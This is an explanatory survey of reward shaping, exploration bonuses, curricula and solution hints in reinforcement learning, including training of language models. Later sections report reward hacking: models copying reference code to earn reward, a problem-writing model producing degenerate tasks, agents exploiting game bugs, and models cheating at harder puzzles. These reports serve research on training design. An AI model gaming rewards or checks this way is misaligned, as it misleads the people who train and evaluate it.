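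The proof that learning settles on the right values covers positive η only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or about 0.005 when γ is 0.99. The best η across the Atari games was about 2, roughly 400 times that limit, and nobody has explained why it works.

The method also adds no knowledge of the task. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for one simple learning rule, the method is equivalent to changing the learning rate and the scale of the rewards. On the lock, an agent whose estimates all start at zero would have a potential of zero everywhere, so it would receive no shaping reward until it opened the lock by chance.

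## Rewards for novelty and curiosity

An *exploration bonus* is a shaping reward for reaching states that are new or surprising to the agent, regardless of the task. Designers usually multiply it by a weight before adding it to the task reward.

A designer can reward novelty without knowing the goal, so she can use the same bonus on very different tasks. To reward a robot arm for approaching a brick, she has to know that the brick matters. The novelty bonus for a state also shrinks as the agent revisits it, so in the best case the hint fades as the agent learns.

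On the 20-step lock, an agent that gets past the tenth press for the first time receives a large bonus there. The bonus draws it back to that point until it has tried both buttons, even though it has never opened the lock.

### Counting visits

The oldest kind of bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has visited a state:

bonus = 1/√N

If the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root is used because the uncertainty in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable.

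On the screens of a video game, which hardly ever repeat, N is almost always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced N with a *pseudo-count*. They train a model that gives every screen a probability, based on the screens the agent has seen so far. When a screen appears, they note its probability ρ, train the model on that screen once, and note the new probability ρ′. They then ask what visit count N̂, out of a total of n̂ visits, would explain the change:

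ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving these two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises the model's probability for it from 2% to 2.97%, the pseudo-count is 2. If the probability rises only to 2.0098%, the pseudo-count is 200, because the model had little left to learn about that screen. Similar screens share their counts, so the agent gets only a small bonus for a familiar room in which one enemy has moved.

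Bellemare and colleagues checked the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero when the chicken first got there, and then grew roughly in line with the real count. It stayed well below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the chicken had visited about 100 times as often.

### Rewarding prediction errors

Another kind of bonus relies on neural networks making smaller errors on data similar to their training data. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) use a network with fixed random weights to turn each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. They train a second network, the predictor, to produce the same numbers from the screens the agent sees. The bonus for a screen is the predictor's squared error, which is high for unfamiliar screens and falls as the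 predictor trains on similar ones.

A perfect predictor would match the random network even on screens the agent had never seen, so the bonus would vanish everywhere. To see whether this happens, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of examples grew, so ordinary training did not make the predictor generalise well enough to eliminate the bonus.

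They also treat a "game over" differently for the two rewards. The agent's total bonus carries on into the next game, because otherwise the agent would avoid a risky jump towards an unexplored room. The total task reward stops at the end of each game, because otherwise the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the other Atari games

Researchers tested these bonuses mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To earn its first reward, the agent must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy, and climb another ladder to a key (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). DQN, an early deep learning agent, scored 0 after 200 million frames of play.

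With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to travel through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points. Two years later, Burda and colleagues' best agents often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Even agents that received no task reward found more than half of the rooms. The final average scores on six hard games show how much depended on the game and on what the network had to predict:

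| Game | PPO, no bonus | Bonus for errors on the random network | Bonus for errors about the next screen | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

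The bonus helped less with decisions whose benefits come much later. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six locked doors, and each key works only once. To finish, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, even though using them on easier doors earns points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, so the agent rarely discovered that it should save them.

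These results came from different learning algorithms trained for different lengths of time, up to almost 2 billion frames. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested every bonus with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, trained for 200 million frames. It compared the bonuses with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally takes a random one.

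On Montezuma's Revenge, the random-network bonus and two versions of pseudo-counts all reached about 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. On the other six hard games the methods did not visibly differ, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy was clearly better. Across 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. Taïga and colleagues then tried choosing the bonus weights on five different games and, separately, training for 1 billion frames, but neither changed the overall result.

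They attribute this to Rainbow storing its experiences and replaying the informative ones more often, which lets it learn from a rare success without a bonus to lead it there again. The results on Venture fit this explanation. PPO scored nothing there without a bonus, but Rainbow with ε-greedy had already reached 1,460 after 50 million frames, slightly more than with the random-network bonus. The results on Private Eye fit less well, because Rainbow did poorly there with or without that bonus. The comparison may also understate Burda and colleagues' method. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, that they used only the method's bonus, without other techniques that had been critical to its score.

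These scores are no longer the best. By 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues had reached 400,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge with Go-Explore, which returns to places it has already reached before exploring further. Other researchers had matched human experts by using demonstrations. Taïga and colleagues' finding still matters for a designer choosing a hint, because success on that one game did little to predict performance on the other 59.

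### The noisy television and the blank wall

Rewarding an agent for errors in predicting the next screen has a well-known weakness. If a television in the environment shows random static, the agent can never learn to predict it, so the bonus never shrinks. An agent that maximises the bonus will keep watching the television.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still reached the reward consistently with enough training.

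The same thing can happen without a television. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues' agent with the next-screen bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random times, so nobody could predict whether a step near the doorway would take it through. This agent scored 400, well below the agent with no bonus. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* mentions a similar problem in an agent trained to play Pokémon, where the noise came from flickering bushes.

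Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed in 1991 to reward the reduction in prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because its predictions never improve, but measuring improvement takes a lot of computation with large networks. Another remedy is to predict only the features of the screen that the agent can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this fails if the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then cause the noise.

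Random network distillation avoids most of the problem because the predictor's target depends only on the current screen and involves no chance. The agent soon loses interest in a television that switches between a few pictures, though an endless supply of new pictures would still hold its attention. Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to survive.

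Some designers reward the agent for seeing what it expected, which is the opposite of a novelty reward. This can teach an agent to avoid danger, but in a safe environment it can most easily avoid surprise by staring at a blank wall.

### Information and opportunity

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) traces both failures to the same cause. It treats learning itself as a decision problem, whose state includes where the agent is now and everything it has observed since training began. A learning algorithm is then a kind of policy, since it chooses the next action based on all this experience. The best algorithm earns the highest average return over the environments the agent might face, counting the rewards it earns or misses while learning.

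In this larger problem, the value of a situation is the sum of two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the agent's current position would be worth to the best learner if it had learned nothing since the start. The *value of information* is the difference made by what it has learned.

In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving between the weed and a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. With 10% probability, eating at the bush gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. With γ at 0.95, staying on the weed forever has a discounted return of 420. Trying the bush once, and returning only if it has no food, has an expected discounted return of 600.

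Many standard learning algorithms would never try the bush. They compare fixed policies using their current estimates, and don't account for being able to change policy after learning more. Moving to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth only 280, so such an algorithm chooses the weed even if it is given all the probabilities. A bonus for trying new things can stand in for the value of being able to change policy, which the algorithm leaves out.

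The caterpillar's situation is worth 637 before its first bite at the bush. After the bite, it is worth 3,000 if there is food and 394 if there is none, so the value of information is 2,363 or −243. Under this definition, bad news counts as a loss even though finding out was the right decision.

A bonus helps when it tracks at least one of these values. A reward for getting closer to a goal usually tracks opportunity, and a reward for novelty often tracks information. Static gives the agent new observations that cannot help it earn more reward, so their value is zero however large the prediction error. A penalty for surprise makes sense when unpredictable places offer poor opportunities. It could reasonably keep a driverless taxi away from an erratic driver, but it could also make the taxi avoid Times Square because of its changing advertisements.

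This account is more useful for explaining failures than for calculating a good bonus. Calculating either value exactly would require solving the larger decision problem, which is usually much harder than the original task.

### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

Lidayan and colleagues also extend potential-based shaping to this larger problem. The potential Φ now depends on the agent's whole history h, including earlier attempts, and the shaping reward is

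F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

where h′ is the history after one more step. The potential could be the number of different states the agent has visited, for example, which no function of the current state could express. What the designer gains depends on what she is optimising.

In *meta-learning*, an outer training process adjusts a learning algorithm so that it learns well across many tasks. If the outer process uses a shaping reward of this form, the best learning algorithms stay the same, whatever the potential. The proof follows the one for ordinary potentials. For any other kind of shaping reward, there is some problem in which it makes a worse learning algorithm look best.

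The guarantee is weaker for an ordinary policy trained on a single task, which is what most designers train. It requires a potential that has an upper limit and never falls during training. For any margin ε > 0, there is then a point in training after which every policy that maximises the shaped return comes within ε of the best possible task return. This holds because a potential that only rises towards a limit must eventually almost stop rising, and it then can't give any policy a noticeable advantage. The theorem does not establish how long this takes or guarantee that the agent will find such a policy.

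Lidayan and colleagues showed the difference in a small experiment with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When they used the number of different levers tried as the potential, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the rewarding one. With a direct bonus for varied behaviour, it kept leaving that lever to pull others.

Lidayan and colleagues tested the meta-learning result on a *bandit* problem, a choice between two slot-machine arms. One arm paid with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the learner had ten pulls to find and use the better one. Without shaping, meta-learning began with learners that switched arms too much and slowly corrected this. The researchers then added shaping, using a potential equal to the number of times the learner had pulled whichever arm paid first. This produced good learners sooner, and they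 still reached the best strategy. When the same number was given as a direct reward, the learners stuck with the first arm that paid, even when it was the worse one, and never reached the best strategy.

For ordinary policies, they used PPO on Mountain Car and compared three hints based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

| Hint | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance, as a direct reward | The car went further early on, then learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the reward |
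| Distance, as an ordinary potential | The hint did no harm but did not help |
| Greatest distance so far, as a potential over the history | The car learned to reach the goal sooner than without a hint |

An ordinary potential penalises the car whenever it rolls back down, which it has to do to gain speed. Using the greatest distance reached so far avoids this penalty, because that distance never decreases. The hint still depends on knowing that moving away from the bottom in either direction is useful, so it is closer to task-specific shaping than to general curiosity. The harm from the direct reward depended on its weight.

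### Converting an existing bonus

A designer may prefer to keep a bonus that already works and remove only the incentive to exploit it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) does this by giving the bonus as usual until the last step of an attempt, then subtracting all of it. Suppose an attempt has three steps, the first two earn bonuses of 1 and 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The last step then carries a deduction of 1.53, which is slightly more than 1.5 because later rewards are discounted. After discounting, the bonuses and the deduction add up to zero in every attempt, so they cannot change which policy is best. The proof requires that no bonus depend on the agent's later actions, which holds for counts and prediction errors.

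The method works as a hint because the deduction comes so late that the agent follows the bonuses for a while before it learns that the deduction cancels them. But the large deduction can also teach the agent that the places it reaches late in an attempt are bad, when these are often the places it most needs to explore. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a *normalised* version, which first subtracts the average bonus from each step's bonus so that the final deduction is close to zero on average.

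They tested both versions on a grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The original bonus was a weight divided by the number of times the agent had visited its current position in that attempt. This count resets with each attempt, so the bonus doesn't fade over training as it would if visits were counted across all attempts. The table gives the number of training steps until the agent reached the goal reliably and, in brackets, the average length of its attempts after that.

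| Weight of bonus, γ | No bonus | Original bonus | Converted | Converted and normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005, 0.99 | 2.95 million (35.9) | 1.46 million (37.3) | 2.29 million (37.1) | 1.67 million (36.4) |
| 0.02, 0.995 | Never | 2.88 million (60.5) | Never | 1.67 million (51.8) |
| 0.025, 0.995 | Never | 6.07 million (62.0) | Never | 1.26 million (51.2) |

With the larger weights, the original bonus often made it worthwhile to wander before finishing. The normalised version eliminated these detours and cut much of the training time. With the smallest weight, the original bonus did little harm and was slightly faster. The simple conversion failed in the two harder settings, although the theorem applies equally to both conversions.

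In a second test, the agent had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal. An agent without a bonus learned the route. With the random-network bonus or its simple conversion, the agent never reached the goal, but with the normalised conversion it did as well as with no bonus. Forbes and colleagues had deliberately chosen a bonus that was unhelpful in such a small environment. On a longer cliff, where the agent needed more help, it earned significantly more with the normalised conversion than with no bonus, but it still usually fell off, and no agent learned a stable route.

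Lidayan and colleagues object to taking back the whole bonus at the end of each attempt, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They propose splitting a next-screen bonus into two potentials. One measures how unfamiliar the current state is to a fixed model, and the other is the best accuracy the prediction model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. The agent cannot keep raising either potential by watching static.

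In a row of eight states with a noisy television near the start, the original bonus trapped the agent when the bonus was weighted heavily enough. With the two potentials, the agent reached the reward at the far end sooner than it did without a bonus. The test confirms that the conversion removes the trap, but the faster learning may be partly due to how Lidayan and colleagues chose the fixed model's errors. They set the errors by hand and made them largest in the half of the row that contained the reward.

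## Training on easier tasks first

A novelty bonus adds a second reward, which the agent may learn to maximise at the expense of the first. A designer can avoid this by leaving the reward unchanged and using a *curriculum*, a planned order of training tasks, starting points or difficulty levels, usually from easy to hard.

The designer can make the task easier, as Selfridge, Sutton and Barto did when they gave their cart a longer track. In simulation she can change the physics, as Randløv (2000) proposed in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*. Or she can leave the task unchanged and start the agent close to the goal. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces this idea to a 1996 experiment by Asada and colleagues, whose robot learned to shoot a ball from positions near the goal and then from further away. A designer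 whose reward has many terms can also introduce them in stages, although this does change the reward for part of training.

### Why the task reward can stay the same

Moving the starting point does not change what the agent should learn, because the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there. If the left button is correct after ten presses, it is correct whether the agent made those presses or the designer set the lock to that point. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) states more generally that a policy that is best for one set of starting points is also best for another, as long as both sets cover the same states.

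The condition matters because an agent that never practises the first few presses may get them wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the optimal policy, and a nearly optimal one may make most of its mistakes in states where training seldom starts.

Training on an easier version of the task has no such guarantee. A cart on a long track can drift in ways that would end the attempt on a short one, so the agent has to finish training on the real task.

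### Opening the lock backwards

Suppose the designer can set the 20-step lock to any point in its sequence. She first starts the agent one press from the end, where a random press opens the lock half the time, so the agent needs two tries on average. She then starts it two presses from the end. The agent has already learned the last press, so it has only one new button to find, which again takes about two tries. Learning all 20 steps this way takes about 40 attempts, compared with about a million for random pressing from the start.

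Attempts grow linearly with the number of steps, but presses grow quadratically, because each step back makes a successful attempt one press longer. On average, each step takes one failed attempt of a single press and one successful attempt that runs to the end, so the total is 20 + (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 230 presses. This explains why OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) gives the learning time as linear in the number of steps, while Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, call it quadratic.

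Salimans and Chen checked this on a "cliff walk" that works like the lock: at each step, one action is correct and the other makes the agent fall. Over 20 runs at each length, training time grew exponentially with length when the agent always started at the beginning, but quadratically when its starting point moved back from the end.

The figure of 40 attempts is for an agent that learns a press from one success and never forgets it. Real agents learn gradually. One that gets each learned press right 90% of the time would complete the last 19 presses in only 13.5% of its attempts, so even a correct first press would usually earn nothing. At 99% per press, it would complete them 83% of the time. The agent therefore needs a lot of practice at each stage before the designer moves the start back.

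### Robots that start at the goal

Florensa and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with seven joints on two tasks. In one, it had to place a tight-fitting ring on a peg. In the other, it had to insert a key, turn it, push it in and turn it back. The arm was rewarded only for finishing the task. A reward for bringing the ring closer to the bottom of the peg would have taught the arm to hold the ring beside the peg instead of lifting it over the top.

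The method needs just one example of a finished state. It starts the arm there, makes random movements for up to 50 steps, and uses the positions the arm passes through as new starting points. After some training, it keeps the starting points from which the arm succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time and makes random movements from those. The starting points gradually spread away from the finished state as the arm improves.

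Florensa and colleagues compared this curriculum with training from starting points spread over the whole area around the goal. Without the curriculum, the arm succeeded in about 10% of tests on the ring task and 2% on the key task, and only where the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. With the curriculum, it learned to succeed from a wide range of distant positions. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal made little difference on the ring task and made results considerably worse on the key task.

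The method also assumes that random movements can lead back from the goal to the real starting points. This is true of many assembly tasks but not of the lock, because no press returns an open lock to the state one press before it opened. For the lock, the designer would have to set the intermediate states herself or record them from someone who knows the sequence.

### One recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge

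Salimans and Chen took their starting points from a single recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge. They played it with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. The agent began near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts scored at least as many points as the recording did from that point on, the program moved the starting point slightly earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

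The agent's reward was the game's score, so it did not have to imitate the recording. It scored 74,500 points, mostly by following the recording's route and picking up more diamonds. Random play in this game earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen found that moving the starting point back gradually was vital, and that a fixed timetable did not work well on a game this hard.

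The result seems to have come from a single successful run, which took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames. OpenAI acknowledged that some runs never converged, and the method failed on Gravitar and Pitfall. The agent also relied on the game responding the same way each time. When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the agent's average score fell to 10,000. Burda and colleagues' agent scored nearly as much, 8,152, using a novelty bonus and no recording, though it had trained with this kind of noise.

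### Adding reward terms in stages

A robot's reward often combines a task with constraints, such as moving smoothly or using little force. Suppose a competent robot earns 0.8 per step from the task and loses 0.3 for the force it uses, so it gains 0.5 per step by moving. A robot early in training that earns only 0.1 from the task, with the same penalty, loses 0.2 per step by moving and may learn to keep still.

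In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) first trained agents on the reward terms for the task, then added the terms for the constraints. The switch happened automatically once the agent's value estimates suggested that it had learned the task. They tested this on 15 standard simulated control tasks with a penalty for large actions, and on a simulated mobile robot.

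The curriculum helped more when the constraints were heavier. With the largest penalty, agents trained on the full reward from the start failed to learn several tasks, including making a simulated figure run, and earned most of their reward by satisfying the constraint. Agents trained with the curriculum learned these tasks. The curriculum made no difference on tasks that agents could not learn even without the penalty.

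To find out why it worked, Freitag and colleagues erased the agent's stored experience before the second stage, which had little effect, and reset its network, which removed most of the benefit. The agent needed the behaviour it had learned in the first stage, because once it had that behaviour, the full reward favoured doing the task. Some agents still lost a successful policy after the switch to the full reward. Freitag and colleagues also cite an earlier project that used three reward stages and found them largely ineffective.

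Staging reverses the annealing that Christiano recommends for hints. The designer initially leaves out reward terms that she wants, then adds them so that the agent finishes training on the complete reward.

### Curricula compared with other hints

Few experiments have compared these kinds of help directly. Pocius, Isele and colleagues (2018) did so in *Comparing Reward Shaping, Visual Hints, and Curriculum Learning*, using a Minecraft task in which an agent had to find a target in a two-room building. They used two training layouts in four sequences, with or without a penalty for distance from the target, and with or without blue floor tiles to mark the way. They trained one network for each of the 16 combinations and tested each network in 120 buildings.

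The training sequence and its combination with the coloured tiles had the clearest effects on how close the agent got to the target. The distance penalty had less effect.

The comparison is weaker than its headline result suggests. Together, the statistically significant effects explain less than a tenth of the variation in the final distance. Only one network was trained per combination, so it is hard to tell a good method from a lucky training run. The experiment also had no group trained directly on the test layouts, so it shows that the choice of curriculum mattered but not how much a curriculum helps compared with none.

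### Letting a program choose the tasks

A training program can pick each task by how often the agent currently succeeds at it. Tasks with an intermediate success rate are usually best. For language models trained with GRPO, *Learning on the Job* (2025) puts the strongest learning signal at a success rate of 50%.

This follows from how GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average. If the success rate is p, correct attempts are 1 − p above the average and wrong ones are p below it. The average distance is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Rare successes also leave many groups with no signal at all:

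| Success rate | Average distance from the mean reward | Chance that eight attempts all earn the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 0.375 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 92% |

The strongest signal need not produce the best model. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a small language model on school mathematics questions. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and the program used the question only if the number of correct answers fell in a chosen range. One version kept this range at three to five. Another started with questions the model usually got right and moved to harder ones whenever progress stalled. The results are averages over three runs:

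| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO on all questions | 64.4% |
| Easiest first, in an order fixed before training | 65.2% |
| Always three to five correct out of eight | 64.5% |
| In stages, up to two to four correct | 65.9% |
| In stages, up to one to three correct | 64.1% |

Training on problems slightly beyond medium difficulty helped, but going further undid the gain. Li and colleagues found this pattern in all three runs, though the differences were small. The best curriculum led to about nine more correct answers on the 1,319 test questions than the fixed order did.

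They also tracked how difficulty changed during ordinary training. Of 270 questions that started at medium difficulty, only 56 were still medium at the end, so a list of suitable questions goes out of date quickly. The fixed order still did nearly as well as the best curriculum. Its ranking of questions from easy to hard stayed roughly right even as most of them became easier.

### What a curriculum can distort

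An agent can forget easy tasks while it practises hard ones. To prevent this, Florensa and colleagues took a third of each round's starting points from earlier rounds. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows this forgetting in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network was first trained on images in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, then trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on the rare digits. Its chance of giving a correct answer within several tries rose at first, then fell as it got worse at the common digits.

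Early training can also produce behavior that is hard to change. In the same experiments, the more unbalanced the first stage was, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. Nguyen and colleagues found that language models improved mainly on the easy problems in sets of mathematics problems of mixed difficulty.

Starting near the goal also requires being able to place the agent in a chosen state. A designer can do this in a simulator, but she cannot start a real robot halfway through a fall. Irpan (2018) objected that Go-Explore, which used Salimans and Chen's method in its second stage, needs a simulator that can be reset to arbitrary states. Language models largely avoid this problem because a designer can give a model the first part of a solution and let it continue.

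A curriculum also doesn't fix faults in the environment. Salimans and Chen's agent is sometimes given as an example. About nine minutes into its game, a key that the agent had already taken reappeared, and the agent used it to follow a different route from the one in the recording. The notes to OpenAI's code, which survive in jperl's copy, *atari-reset*, describe this as exploiting "a flaw in the emulator", the program that runs the old game on a modern computer. But Salimans and Chen call it "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" in their paper and explain that the key returns after enough time has passed.

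The paper's explanation is more specific and probably the later of the two, so this case is poor evidence of an exploit. If the key is meant to return, the agent learned a rule its teachers did not know. Either way, the incentive came from the game's score, and the curriculum gave the agent a lot of practice in a part of the game it would otherwise have rarely reached.

Another agent did find a real bug in Montezuma's Revenge. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how an agent carrying a key can earn a reward by jumping from a rope onto a platform in the middle room of a level, which uses up the key. The researchers blocked this by checking the screen for that situation and ending the attempt if a reward arrived. The agent found the bug while exploring without a curriculum, so a curriculum is not needed to reach such bugs.

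An agent can also use the rules in ways a designer dislikes without exploiting a bug. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a later version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance sooner, because losing a life carried no penalty. This became a problem only because a bug in the emulator stopped a player on its last life from reaching the next level, so the researchers had to end each attempt at the first death.

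### When a model writes its own tasks

A model that writes tasks for another model also needs a reward, which it can exploit. Florensa and colleagues tried an early system of this kind in a maze, where one policy, "Alice", proposed starting points for another, "Bob". Alice often got stuck proposing a narrow range of poor starting points.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a clearer case in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They wanted a language model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For each statement the model had not yet proved, a copy called the Conjecturer wrote a related, easier one for practice. The Conjecturer received no reward if every attempt at its problem failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30%. Otherwise its reward was 1 minus the success rate, which was highest for problems that the other model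 solved only rarely.

Over a long run, the Conjecturer learned to write statements with long, convoluted conclusions. More than 80% of the statements joined several claims with "or", compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. Such a statement can presumably be hard to work through without requiring new mathematics, since proving one of its claims is enough. The Conjecturer produced more usable practice problems than before, but they helped less with the original problems.

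Bailey and colleagues added a third copy, the Guide, to score how relevant and clearly written each problem was, and multiplied the Conjecturer's reward by that score. The problems then stayed close to the originals in length and form. The projected share of statements the model would eventually prove rose modestly, from 65.5% to 67.1%. Even the version with degenerate problems did better than training without practice problems. When the Conjecturer neither saw the unsolved statements nor had a Guide, its problems were hard but gave no improvement.

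A simpler safeguard is to stop training the Conjecturer, so that it has no reward to exploit. But when this was tried, the other model soon mastered the kinds of problems the Conjecturer could write and ran out of useful practice.

Invalid tasks can do more damage than useless ones. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes short Python programs and another predicts what they print. A filter normally runs each program and rejects those that do not work. Without the filter, training collapsed and did not recover, whichever rewards the researchers gave the two models.

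### How fast should tasks get harder?

Some argue against making tasks hard too soon. A beginner chess program that plays only against a far stronger program never wins. If it also earns a reward for captures, it may learn to capture pieces while still losing every game.

In language models, the danger is that the rare attempts that succeed may have cheated. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A smaller model often copied the slow reference program it was supposed to replace. It could seldom write a correct program itself, so the copies were probably the only attempts that received any reward. The common form of GRPO makes this worse because it divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 2.65,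 even if it cheated.

The researchers switched to a more capable model, but it still found ways to leave the difficult part of the program unchanged, so they had to tighten the rules on what earned a reward.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested the effect of difficulty more directly. Without a monitor, every run on hard problems, which the model solved 20% of the time before training, ended in reward hacking. On easier problems, which it solved 49% of the time before training, 60% of runs did, and the hacking began later. Difficulty can also affect how often models cheat when they are not being trained further. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the models tested cheated more often at puzzles such as Wordle as the puzzles got harder.

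Training on hard problems can reinforce bad habits even when the model isn't cheating. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that when a model reached the right answer to a problem it rarely solved, its reasoning was often flawed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for answering a geometry problem with only the number 40. Training on a single hard problem like this sometimes improved the model's performance on other problems, but in many cases made it much worse.

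But easy tasks can also teach shortcuts. The same study examined the models' internals and found that easy problems strengthened patterns associated with answering directly and weakened those associated with careful reasoning. If a model can answer correctly without working through a problem, the reward does not favour working through it. Medium problems strengthened both calculation and multi-step reasoning, and gave the largest improvements. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set, which also included hard ones.

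Nguyen and colleagues' experiments give a reason to keep some hard problems in training. These problems did the most to extend what a model could solve, although too much training on them made it worse at easy ones. Similarly, Li and colleagues' model improved when trained on moderately hard questions but got worse when trained on harder ones.

A designer can tell from the success rate whether the agent has something to learn from, but not what it is learning. Two agents may both succeed half the time, one by reasoning and the other by guessing from the form of the question. Before making the tasks harder, the designer can read a sample of the successful attempts and check whether the agent's method would also work on the harder tasks.

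## Giving language models part of the solution

A designer can start a language model partway through a task by writing part of the solution into the prompt. This became a common way to train on hard questions in 2025 and 2026. The model first tries a question unaided. If every rollout fails, the training program adds a hint, such as the opening lines of a worked solution or a short plan, and the model tries again. Unlike a curriculum of easier tasks, this method keeps the question and the verifier's reward the same. The program withdraws the hints as the model improves, and at test time the model sees only the question.

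### How much help a question needs

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that G rollouts, each succeeding with probability p, include the mixture of successes and failures that GRPO needs:

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

If the model solves a question once in 1,000 tries, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success and produce a learning signal. If a hint raises the success rate to 0.2, 97% of groups contain a success. A hint that raises the rate to 0.99 is too strong, because only 15% of groups then contain a failure and the rest produce no learning signal.

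The formula also implies that hints should be consistent. If half of a question's hints are useless and the other half raise the success rate to 0.4, the average rate is still 0.2, but only half of the groups produce a signal. Liao and colleagues therefore use one hint for the whole group.

When the hint is the start of a worked solution, showing more of the solution makes the hint stronger. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured this on hard mathematics problems. The model's success rate was 9% with no help and only 79% even with the entire solution in view, when it could have copied the answer. *Max Out GRPO Signal* adjusts the hint's length during training to keep the share of correct rollouts near a target, then gradually reduces the length to zero.

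The method also works outside mathematics. In *Learning from Unreachable Rewards*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recommend products by writing a short code for each one that narrows from a broad category to a single item. As with the lock, one wrong early choice makes success impossible. They revealed the shortest piece of the code from which the model could find the right product, and only for examples it could not otherwise get right. The share of examples without a learning signal fell from over 70% to below 20%.

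### Who writes the hint

Liao and colleagues have the model write its own hints. When every attempt in a group fails, the model reads a reference solution and writes a plan that describes the procedure without carrying it out. If the next group also fails, the model writes a more detailed plan, up to a third level of detail. Having the current version of the model write these plans worked better than using plans written once before training, even when the researchers prepared ten different plans per question.

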